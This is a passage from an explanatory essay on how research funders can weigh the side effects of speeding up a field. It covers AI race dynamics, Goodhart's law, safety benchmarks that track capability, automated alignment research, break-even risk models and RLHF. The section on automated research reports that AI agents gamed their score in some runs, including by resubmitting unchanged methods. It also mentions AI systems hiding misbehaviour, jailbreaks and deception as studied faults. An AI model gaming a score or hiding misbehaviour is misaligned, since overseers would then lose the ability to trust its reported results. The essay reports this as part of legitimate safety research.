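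A better test would compare competitors' training schedules, chip orders and hiring plans from before each pause with what they did afterwards. It would also need a group of developers with no reason to react, to separate the effect of the pause from the industry's general growth. Even then, researchers could learn little from two short interruptions at one company about a year-long pause, which would give investors and customers time to leave.

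### When others follow

Competitors sometimes have reasons to slow down together. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies deciding when to release an AI system. A large advantage from being first leads them to release too early. But a company may also wait and learn from a rival's experience. If it would learn a lot by waiting, it has less reason to rush its own release when a careful competitor delays.

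*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, so a safety advance could restart a race by lowering the risk. The companies find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when they can hide what their systems can do, so an outside inspection that shows each company what the other is building could make mutual restraint easier.

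Leakage is negative when a company cuts back and its rivals follow. If a company cancels 100 units of risky research and its competitors respond by cancelling another 20, total research falls by 120. A funder could encourage this by paying for work that makes restraint easy to check and copy. In a small example from OpenAI's September tests, some of the flaws that its agents found were in open-source software, and the company reported them to the software's maintainers. Competitors that use that software can install the resulting patches without pausing their own training.

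## Choosing a measure of progress that does not mislead

After a few years, the foundation will want to know whether its grants worked so it can choose the next ones. The easiest things to measure are the numbers of papers, patents, and researchers, and scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). All of these can rise in the target field while the grants harm other fields.

Suppose the staff have three proposals for sensor research and know their effects, in units that already allow for how good or bad faster progress in each field would be:

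| Project | Gain in sensors | Effect elsewhere | Net effect | Rank by gain in sensors | Rank by net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −9 | 1 | First | Third |
| 2 | 7 | −2 | 5 | Second | Second |
| 3 | 5 | +1 | 6 | Third | First |

Project 1 might recruit from vaccine laboratories, while project 3 trains new graduates and develops a method that those laboratories can also use. If the foundation can afford only one project and chooses by progress in sensors, it gets a net effect of 1 instead of 6.

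The usual counts don't even measure the first column well. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026). That rise is too large to reflect useful research alone, since AI systems can now write whole papers. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited how many papers an author could submit each month, after a surge of poor automated submissions.

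The number of patents rises when a company decides to patent a larger share of its inventions. Headcount is also becoming harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could let a company do the same research with fewer people, or make people more valuable while some tasks still need them.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selecting by a measure or acting on it can break its link with the goal. The paper's examples come mostly from outside research policy, but all four can affect a funder.

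**Selection on noise.** In their simplest model, a measure equals the goal plus a random error, so the highest scores tend to have large errors as well as good results. A funder that renews the laboratories with the most citations will renew some that were just lucky. In the foundation's table, the gain in sensors equals the net effect plus the harm elsewhere (10 = 1 + 9 for project 1), so the harm corresponds to the error. If net effects and harms vary independently and equally widely across many proposals, a proposal 4 units above average on sensors will typically be only 2 units above average on net effect.

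*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this is the easiest variant to correct for, because a funder can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But if every score is equally noisy, the discount leaves the ranking unchanged. The staff need information about the harm itself to move project 3 above project 1.

The damage done by selection also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows mathematically that pushing a measure too far can be useless or harmful, depending on how the errors are distributed. If most sensor projects do little harm but a few take a neighbouring field's specialists, those few may make up most of the projects with the most impressive results.

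**Extreme values.** A relationship can hold over the observed range and fail outside it. Suppose ten past grants, each for fewer than 20 posts, took hardly anyone from vaccine research. A grant for 500 posts could use up the supply of new graduates and start taking staff from vaccine laboratories. The foundation could expand in steps and check where recruits come from at each one, though it may still fail to anticipate a sharp change.

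TruthfulQA is a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) recounts that scores at first fell as models grew, then rose as models grew larger still. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling.

Fields that progress quickly often have many doctoral students, partly because an important discovery both attracts students and makes further progress possible. A ministry that pays for 200 studentships in a stagnant field may do some good, but without such a discovery it can't expect the rate of progress it saw in the faster fields.

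Other people may **game the measure** by changing their behaviour to raise it. In a hypothetical example from an EA Forum entry, a university promotes researchers for publishing many papers, and some respond by splitting one paper into three incomplete ones or sending seriously flawed work to undemanding journals. Similarly, if the foundation rewards growth in sensor research, a vaccine laboratory could relabel its air-sampling work as sensor research, raising the number of sensor researchers without anyone doing different work. Better statistics wouldn't prevent this, because the laboratory could respond to those too.

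### When a past correlation stops holding

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to forecast the effects of their policies. The models relied on relationships in past data, but people make plans according to the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the relationships used to forecast its effects. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this argument, known as the Lucas critique, as closely related to Goodhart's law.

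Suppose that after each outbreak over 20 years, the health ministry asked for money for sensors and vaccines as a single package, so whenever public funding for sensors rose by 10 per cent, funding for vaccines rose by 4 per cent. The foundation concludes from this pattern that a push for sensors will help vaccines too, and promises to pay for sensors. The ministry then no longer needs the package. It asks for ventilation money instead, and vaccines lose the increase that used to come with sensors.

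More years of data wouldn't have warned the staff, since the ministry had never faced a foundation that paid for sensors. The staff would have learned more by asking how the ministry set its budget. The labour-market estimates have the same weakness. If researchers have only ever seen short grants, their past movements will understate how many would retrain for a permanent programme.

### Safety scores that follow capability

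Developers and funders often use benchmarks to judge progress in AI safety, but some safety scores, like those for truthfulness, tend to rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how common this is. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety.

The team first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score.

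They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour, and compared the two orders. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
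| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Avoiding social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | Three attack methods | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
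| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | Three parts of WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

The choice of formula can decide the result even when the property being measured is the same. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 90 per cent confidence, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, also rewards accuracy, so it is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. A measure of calibration error alone is zero for both. Across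 the language models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. An alternative is to compare safety methods on the same model, so that developers get no credit for using a larger one. Ren and colleagues doubted that the same-model rule would last once a benchmark became popular, because researchers in an earlier field had abandoned a similar control.

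### What the correlations can and can't tell a funder

A property can be important even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models will acquire the property anyway, a grant to improve it may achieve little. But the benchmark may also be a poor test of the property, as Ren's team acknowledges in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A model could learn to recite ethical rules as it became more capable and still ignore them. So the paper's conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research goes further than its evidence, which is about particular tests.

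A strong negative correlation with capability can also mislead. Scores on the weapons test correlate with capability almost as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively, so a developer could improve its score by releasing a weaker model. That model would be less dangerous, but its score wouldn't show that anyone had found a way to make a capable model safe.

The correlations also don't measure how much a score changes. A reader of the post pointed out that a diagram in the paper relied on a benchmark's "slope", a term the methods didn't explain. If doubling a model's training compute raises one safety score by 20 points and another by half a point, a developer can exploit the first much more easily, even if both scores rank the models in the same order.

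The sample of 26 models is also small. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the true value could fall on either side of the 0.4 line. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer share methods and data.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how easily a small sample can mislead. They tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour as harmless seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

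Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in the main score of R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with results on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with those results. The same benchmark can therefore appear to measure capability or something else, depending on which number a developer reports. Wang and colleagues planned some stages of their analysis after seeing earlier results, and they call it exploratory.

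Other follow-up work casts doubt on using a single safety score. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses nine of Ren's benchmarks and finds that many of them barely correlate with one another, apart from the three on jailbreaks. A model that does well on bias may therefore do badly on sycophancy.

Greater capability can also raise some risks while lowering others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes early evidence from several of them that more capable agents are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general improvement would predict. A funder should look for that kind of result, because it shows what a safety method adds beyond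 what greater capability would have delivered anyway.

### Automating what is easy to measure

AI agents improve fastest at tasks where they can try something, get a score and try again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that capability research has more of these tasks. A developer can train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust the training. But nobody can safely deploy a powerful system in a dangerous setting to see whether it misbehaves, so alignment researchers have to use substitute tests and judge how much the results mean. Chan and colleagues also warn that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

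Suppose 80 per cent of the work in capability research and 40 per cent of the work in safety research is easy to score, and agents do that part ten times as fast. The rest still takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that is hard to score + share that is easy to score ÷ 10)

Capability research then goes 3.6 times as fast, and safety research only 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't make safety research go more than 1.7 times as fast. A funder that gave identical agents to both fields would tilt progress away from safety. The shares are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

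There is evidence that agents can do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten known faults, such as deception or sycophancy, in small models. For every fault, the agents' best method also worked on a benchmark they had never seen. The agents' best methods also beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which the researchers had collected proposals.

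As Chen and colleagues say, the comparison with people was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and only chance separated their scores, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The results on the unseen benchmark are better evidence that the methods worked.

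The agents also sometimes gamed the measure. The team caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and in some of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so the main experiment used three to five benchmarks for each fault.

This experiment weakens the claim that safety research as a whole will fall behind. But it covers faults that people had already built good tests for, so within safety research the tilt may also favour known faults over those nobody can yet measure. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the same effect in other sciences, where AI tools draw researchers towards problems with plenty of data and a clear score.

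Counting the agents' output would hide the problem, partly because agents often share mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues also warn. If the errors in 100 studies have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging the studies is only about as reliable as averaging two independent ones.

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track separately how much automation speeds up safety research and capability research. The easiest method is to ask staff on each team how much time AI saves them, but people may overestimate how much a new tool helps and underestimate it once they are used to the tool. Companies could also test agents on typical tasks from both kinds of research. But most existing tests cover software engineering and leave out much of the judgement that makes safety research slow.

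### Watching the fields that lose people

No measure will solve these problems completely. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes some of the distortion as unavoidable. But the foundation can collect evidence for the second column of its table, which most funders leave blank.

One way is to track the donor fields, which lose people or money to the target field. The staff could compare the output of laboratories that recruits leave with the output of similar laboratories that lost nobody, as in the comparison of university departments during the AI boom. This would also detect any benefit from new sensor methods. The approach works less well for a whole field. If the virus field has 400 researchers and its output normally varies by 10 per cent a year, the loss of 20 people is too small to detect. Losses spread thinly over many fields would be even harder to detect.

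The foundation can learn more about individual recruits by following the applicants it narrowly rejects. Azoulay and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared research areas with good and bad luck near the funding line. Suppose that two years after the decision, the 20 applicants just above the line and the 20 just below it are doing the following work:

| Work after two years | Just funded | Just rejected |
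|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 18 | 8 |
| Making viruses spread more easily | 1 | 6 |
| Something else | 1 | 6 |

Simply counting sensor researchers would attribute all 18 to the grant. The comparison suggests that the grant moved only ten of the 20 people into sensors and kept five out of the virus laboratories. These estimates are uncertain because the group is so small, and could range from about five to 15 for sensors and from about one to nine for the virus laboratories.

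The rejected applicants also don't show what would have happened without the grant, because they are looking for work after the foundation has raised pay and filled 100 posts. The comparison therefore measures how winning a post affected an applicant, but not how the programme affected everyone else. It also reveals little about the strongest applicants, who may have had better offers in other fields.

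Asking recruits what they would otherwise have done costs less, and the foundation has already interviewed likely applicants. It should ask every applicant this question before announcing the results, and ask them to name their next-best offer. People may not know, or may give the answer they think a funder wants. The staff can check for this by comparing rejected applicants' answers with what they went on to do. If one in ten said they would join a virus laboratory and three in ten did, the staff should suspect that the funded applicants' answers also understate the share who would have joined one. The staff should also ask each recruit's old employer whether it filled the vacancy.

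The staff should record their predictions before awarding the money, including how many recruits will come from each field and what the ministry will do. Otherwise, once they see the results, they can pick whichever measure makes the grant look best. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports this fault in AI systems that do research. Chen and colleagues guarded against part of it by making each agent describe its method in a document that nobody could change after the results arrived.

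The staff can use written predictions to check the assumptions behind their estimate of what would have happened without the grant, such as the number of recruits from virus laboratories or the ministry's spending on ventilation, but they can't check the estimate itself this way. If their jobs depend on being right, they will be tempted to predict only what they already know, so someone outside the grant team should choose the questions.

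## Adding up the effects and deciding

The foundation's staff now have an estimate, or at least a guess, for each channel and can add them up. They count effort in researcher-years and give each year an invented value: +1 for sensor research, +0.2 for work on advertising software, and −0.5 for making viruses spread more easily. The last value means that the staff would give up one year of sensor work to prevent two years of virus work.

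For a push like this one, the sum over fields becomes

net effect = A × (1 − r) − Σ(w × L) + Σ(w × s × A)

A is the number of researcher-years the push adds to the target field, and r is the share of the benefit that people cancel by changing their behaviour. Σ is the sum over all other fields. For each of these fields, w is the value of a researcher-year, L is the number of researcher-years lost to the push, and s is the spillover, in researcher-years, from each researcher-year added to the target field.

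A is 75 because 25 of the people who fill the 100 posts come from other sensor laboratories. The staff guess that each of the 75 helps virus laboratories as much as 0.4 of an extra researcher would, and that careless users cancel a fifth of the benefit. The last column repeats the calculation for someone who thinks virus work is six times as harmful.

| Effect in one year | Researcher-years | Total if virus work is worth −0.5 | Total if virus work is worth −3 |
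|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor research gains people | +75 | +75 | +75 |
| Advertising software loses people | −25 | −5 | −5 |
| Virus work loses people | −20 | +10 | +60 |
| Virus work gains methods | +30 | −15 | −90 |
| Users take more risks | −15 (of sensor work) | −15 | −15 |
| **Net effect** | | **+50** | **+25** |

The grant looks worthwhile in both columns, but it is twice as good under one view of virus research as under the other. Counting only the target field would have given +75 in both columns and missed that difference.

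Some entries are oversimplified. The totals assign no value to the jobs that the 30 recruits from outside research left, though valuing those jobs at +0.2 each would subtract only 6. The totals also cover only the first three years. From year 4, the health ministry's own posts would have achieved about +20 a year with the milder penalty, so the staff have to subtract that and add the value of the ministry's ventilation.

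The value of +1 assumes that extra researchers would make the sensor available sooner. If the remaining work is mostly steps that must be done one after another, or regulators will not approve any sensor before year nine, the true value could be close to zero. The grant breaks even when a year of sensor research is worth about 0.17 if virus work is valued at −0.5, or about 0.58 if it is valued at −3.

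### Which guess matters most

The staff can find the break-even spillover by setting the net effect to zero and solving for s. If virus work is worth −0.5, the grant does good overall as long as each added sensor researcher helps virus laboratories by less than about 1.73 researcher-years. If it is worth −3, the limit falls to 0.51, not far above the guessed spillover of 0.4.

The spillover limit never falls below about 0.27 (20 divided by 75), however dangerous the virus field is. At that level, the grant adds as much to virus work through knowledge as it takes away by drawing off effort. Below it, the grant slows virus work overall, so it looks better the more dangerous that work is.

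Changing one guess at a time shows where further research would help most:

| Guess | Range tried | Net effect, virus work at −0.5 | Net effect, virus work at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers added to sensors | 33 to 90 | 22 to 60 | 11 to 30 |
| Benefit cancelled by users | None to half | 65 to 28 | 40 to 3 |
| Recruits who would have done virus work (the rest from advertising) | 10 to 30 | 43 to 57 | −7 to 57 |
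| Spillover per added researcher | 0.1 to 1 | 61 to 28 | 93 to −110 |

The spillover is the guess most worth investigating, at least for anyone who thinks virus work is very harmful. The number of added researchers took the most algebra to estimate, but if the losses and spillovers grow in proportion to it, it can change only the size of the grant's net effect, not whether that effect is good or bad.

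The fixed −15 for users' behaviour may also need revising. If users respond by running more virus experiments, that harm should be counted under the virus field, and it grows with the harm done by each year of virus work. At −0.5 a year, −15 represents 30 extra years of virus work. At −3 a year, those 30 years would count as −90, and the grant's net effect would be −50.

Errors in the two guesses can also be linked, since a technique that makes dangerous work much easier may well be one that virologists are keen to copy. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. In the first, virus work is worth −0.5 and the spillover is 0.2. In the second, the figures are −3 and 0.8. The net effects are then about +58 and −65, which average about −4. If the staff averaged each figure across the scenarios before calculating the net effect, they would get +24. They should instead calculate the net effect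 for each scenario and then average the results.

### Two break-even models of whole technologies

Funders have used the same approach on much larger questions. In a 2015 blog post, Nick Beckstead, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether speeding up advanced AI would raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 2100. The post, also called *Differential technological development*, used estimates from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, with 5 percentage points of that from AI.

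Beckstead assumed that the other 14 points were spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, and that safe advanced AI would end all those other risks. Getting it one year sooner would avoid 14/85, or about 0.165 points of risk. The speed-up would cancel that benefit if it raised the risk from AI by the same amount, which is 3.29 per cent of the original 5 points. A ten-year speed-up would break even if it raised the AI risk by about 33 per cent.

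The model doesn't include an estimate of how much riskier a rush would make AI. As an illustration, Beckstead supposed that 20 more years of preparation would halve the risk from 5 points to 2.5. Each year of preparation lost would then add 0.125 points, so speeding up AI would slightly lower total risk. But if AI carried more than about half as much risk as everything else combined, going slower would be better under the same assumptions. The commenter Brian Tomasik thought AI carried close to ten times as much risk as everything else, and drew the opposite conclusion from the same model.

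Beckstead acknowledged the model's limits. He had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried than most people. The 5 per cent figure also already included their assumptions about when AI would arrive and how well people would have prepared. Risks from future technologies are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If AI were due in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology, because AI would have come first anyway. Safe AI might also leave some risks in place, such as nuclear weapons.

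He also left out catastrophes short of extinction and which country or company would develop AI first. He could not say whether preparation becomes more or less productive over time. The same publication might bring AI forward by much more if AI is 20 years away than if it is 100 years away. Because these gaps are serious, the model is more useful for identifying which questions matter than for deciding whether to speed up AI.

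McAleese (2022) made a similar comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He put the risk at 50 per cent if superintelligent AI appeared at once, and guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point, eight times the figure in Beckstead's illustration. This reduction is much larger than the 0.165 points a year that Beckstead gave for other dangers, so delay is clearly better on these figures. Both figures for preparation are guesses, and whether delay is better depends on which one is used.

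Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether it would be good to speed up science as a whole. His main worry is that biology will advance until small groups can engineer deadly viruses, which would begin what he calls the time of perils. His model compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. People lose some income and health because of the pause, but the time of perils starts a year later.

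Clancy first explains the idea with one family. A child is born as the time of perils begins, and that child later has a child. An extra year of science exposes both lives to one more year of danger, with a chance d of dying in it, so it costs 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild benefits from the science, through higher income worth about 0.125 per cent of a lifetime's welfare and longer life worth about 0.261 per cent. The two sides balance when

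2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d is about 0.2%

His full model allows for population growth and for slow delivery of the benefits. In it, the danger begins after 15 years, while the average person waits about 74 years to benefit (20 for science to become technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world). Even so, the break-even risk stays between about 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year. For comparison, COVID-19 killed roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021.

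Clancy estimated the actual danger using a forecasting tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply an added risk of death of about 0.002 per cent a year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers imply about 0.04 per cent. Both are well below the break-even risk, so faster science looks good, provided that no catastrophe ends civilisation.

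Once Clancy includes that possibility, the result depends on how much the long-run future is worth. Under the specialists' forecasts, pausing science is better if the future beyond our present era is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the present world's welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is roughly 19,000 to 91,000 years. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 140, even after they exchanged arguments.

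Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He had answers from only 14 biosecurity specialists, and he worked out the annual risks himself from answers about 2030, 2050 and 2100. A reader can therefore accept the whole model and still disagree with him about whether faster science is good.

Clancy also considers two ways faster science could reduce the danger. Better scientific institutions might make the time of perils safer as well as earlier, but they would need to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2 per cent to make up for bringing it forward a year. A typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality risk by only about 0.26 per cent. Science might also end the time of perils, so speeding it up could bring forward the end as well as the beginning. Both groups of forecasters expected the annual risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, though the superforecasters expected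 only a slight fall.

Clancy's model treats science as a single field with average benefits and dangers. The foundation has a narrower decision to make and more control, because it can fund sensors specifically and choose which sensor projects to support.

### When changing the order can work

Choosing a protective field helps only if the funder can tell which field is protective and can make it move faster than the dangerous one. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say that the strategy requires, in practice, being able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

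The claim has narrowed over time. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed a principle for responsible innovation, which could help even after a harmful technology had spread widely. The revised abstract describes one way to find options, which people should then judge more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the two requirements under a new name. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since finding a protective technology worth considering is much easier than showing that its net effect is good.

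Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology to make it less harmful. Defensive technologies, such as an air sensor in a hospital, reduce the harm without modifying the dangerous technology. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, such as a harmless virus that replaces a dangerous one in experiments.

Sandberg, one of the team, argues in the book chapter *Differential Technology Development* that people can predict a technology's effects more easily when the danger comes from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy.

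Sandberg also describes a bad misjudgement by Soviet military censors. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar, and the censors let him publish the work because they saw no reason to keep it secret. American engineers had his book translated and used it in designing a stealth bomber. The censors were experts whose job was to notice military uses, and they still missed this one, so a foundation that asks two virologists about spillovers shouldn't put too much trust in a reassuring answer.

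Sandberg expects efforts to speed up research to achieve most in understudied fields and in fields that already have a basic technology to improve. The protective technology should also act directly on the problem and be cheap and simple enough to spread. Air sensors meet some of these conditions. A hundred researchers already work on them, and they will probably spread slowly enough for people to observe the effects. But sensors don't act directly on the problem, because someone still has to isolate patients or close a ward after an alarm. The virus-prediction software meets fewer of the conditions, because people could use it for many purposes.

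Experts can disagree even about whether a field's value is positive or negative. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces obviously defensive, because they might help people keep up with AI, and others call them obviously offensive, because a company or government might use them to control people. Such disagreements don't always affect the decision. If a virologist insists that virus work is slightly beneficial, with a value of +0.2, the sensor grant's net effect is +57. With the spillover at 0.4, the net effect is positive unless the value of virus work is below −5.5. So the staff don't have to settle the value of virus work before they decide, unless they think the spillover may be much larger.

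### When the sign is unknown

Suppose the staff settle on −3 for virus work, but think the spillover is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The grant's net effect is then either +70 or −65 a year, an average of +2.5. Ignoring the ministry's plans, funding all 100 posts for five years has an expected value of only 12.5.

The foundation could instead fund ten posts for a year and expand to 100 for the remaining four years only if the trial shows that the spillover is low. If the trial always measured the spillover correctly, this plan would be worth about 140. Even if the trial were correct only four times in five, the plan would be worth about 86, because the foundation would usually avoid expanding when the spillover is high.

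Testing is much less useful when no likely result would change the decision. With virus work at −0.5, a spillover of 0.2 gives about +58 and one of 0.8 gives +35. The foundation would expand either way, so a year's trial would only delay the benefit.

A small trial also has to be able to reveal the harm. Virus laboratories may take several years to adopt a new method, and nobody can withdraw a published method if the trial goes badly. It would be safer for the staff to share early results in confidence with a few virologists and ask how much work the methods would save them. They could also test the reversible parts of the push, such as recruitment, before testing publication.

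If one part of a push causes most of the harm, the staff can redesign that part. Suppose the spillover would be 0.8 because the researchers plan to publish the virus-prediction software. Keeping the software within the project might cut the spillover to 0.3 but make the sensor researchers a fifth less productive. If virus work is valued at −3, the net effect would rise from −65 to about +36, even though the sensors would arrive later. The foundation could also try to recruit more people from virus laboratories, or pay for the other parts of the sensor first.

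If neither testing nor redesign gives a good enough expected result, the foundation should keep its money or fund something else. The case for abstaining is stronger when the harm would be permanent, because the foundation can still make the grant next year but can't undo an outbreak. But if the sensor would stop an outbreak next year, a funder who waits for better evidence bears some responsibility for the delay.

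Other funders complicate the decision. Sandberg discusses the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose ten foundations independently consider a push that would do net harm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 20 foundations, it is about 88 per cent. If nine foundations have examined a proposal and turned it down, the tenth should take that as evidence that its own estimate may be too optimistic.

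Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps when speeding up a field would do good. If each of ten foundations has only a 10 per cent chance of recognising a valuable protective technology, the chance that at least one will fund it is still 65 per cent. If a foundation doesn't know whether the net effect would be good or bad, always deferring to other funders would be as mistaken as never deferring. Sharing estimates helps in both cases. The staff should ask whether the others found a danger, doubted that the sensors would work, or had no interest in the subject, because only the first would be a warning about harm.

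### Do the missing effects cancel?

No estimate of the grant's net effect can include everything that might follow from it. The grant might inspire a student who later cures a disease, or one who later builds a weapon. If the staff have no more reason to expect one than the other, the two possibilities cancel out on average. Refusing the grant would also have unforeseeable effects, so the possibility of such effects is not in itself a reason to refuse.

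Clancy makes an assumption of this kind in his main model. He supposes that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of the world changing so much that past trends no longer help predict a policy's effects. He assumes that a one-year pause in science would change neither the chance of such a break nor how well life goes after it. What happens after the break is therefore the same with or without the pause, so it does not affect the comparison.

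That assumption is reasonable for changes unrelated to the policy, but Clancy drops it when he turns to extinction. An extra year of peril makes people less likely to survive to reach that later world, so that world's value no longer cancels out. Under the specialists' forecasts, including this effect can be enough to make faster science harmful overall.

The count may also omit more harms than benefits, because people who propose a grant think harder about what could go right, and those who would misuse its results don't announce their plans. With virus work at −3, the foundation's total of +25 would disappear if the staff had overlooked just over eight years of virus work a year. At −0.5, the total would disappear only if they had overlooked 100 years of it a year.

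Even effects that cancel out on average make the outcome less certain. If the unmodelled effects average zero but typically add or subtract about 100, a grant with an expected net effect of +50 has roughly a three-in-ten chance of doing harm. A funder who cares only about the average can accept that risk, but one who particularly wants to avoid causing a disaster may not.

The better rule is to let effects cancel only when nobody can name a way in which the push would favour one side. This applies to the student who might do anything. But if virologists could use a published method, that effect belongs in the sum, with a wide range if its size is hard to guess.

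### A checklist

Before committing money or joining a field, a funder or researcher should:

1. Write down what would happen without the push, including what other funders would do with their money.
2. Estimate how many researchers the push adds to the target field, and which fields lose them.
3. Give a year of work in each affected field a value, and ask someone who disagrees to do the same.
4. Add spillovers and changes in users' and rivals' behaviour, working out each scenario separately.
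5. Find the break-even value of each uncertain guess, and investigate the one most likely to change the sign.
6. Ask an outsider to name harms that the sum leaves out, and ask other funders why they declined.
7. Go ahead if the net effect is positive across the plausible range. Otherwise test a part that can be reversed, remove the part that does the harm, or abstain.
8. Set a date for repeating the sum, and decide in advance what result would stop the funding.

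## A past decision examined: training language models on human feedback

Safety researchers have made a real decision like the one in the invented sensor grant example. Between 2017 and 2020, a group at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a step towards aligning AI. OpenAI later used the technique in ChatGPT, and researchers have argued in public, partly with numbers, about whether the work did more harm than good.

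A language model first learns to predict text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. To train it with RLHF, a developer has the model write several answers and asks people which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version,

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

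so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

### Why safety researchers built it

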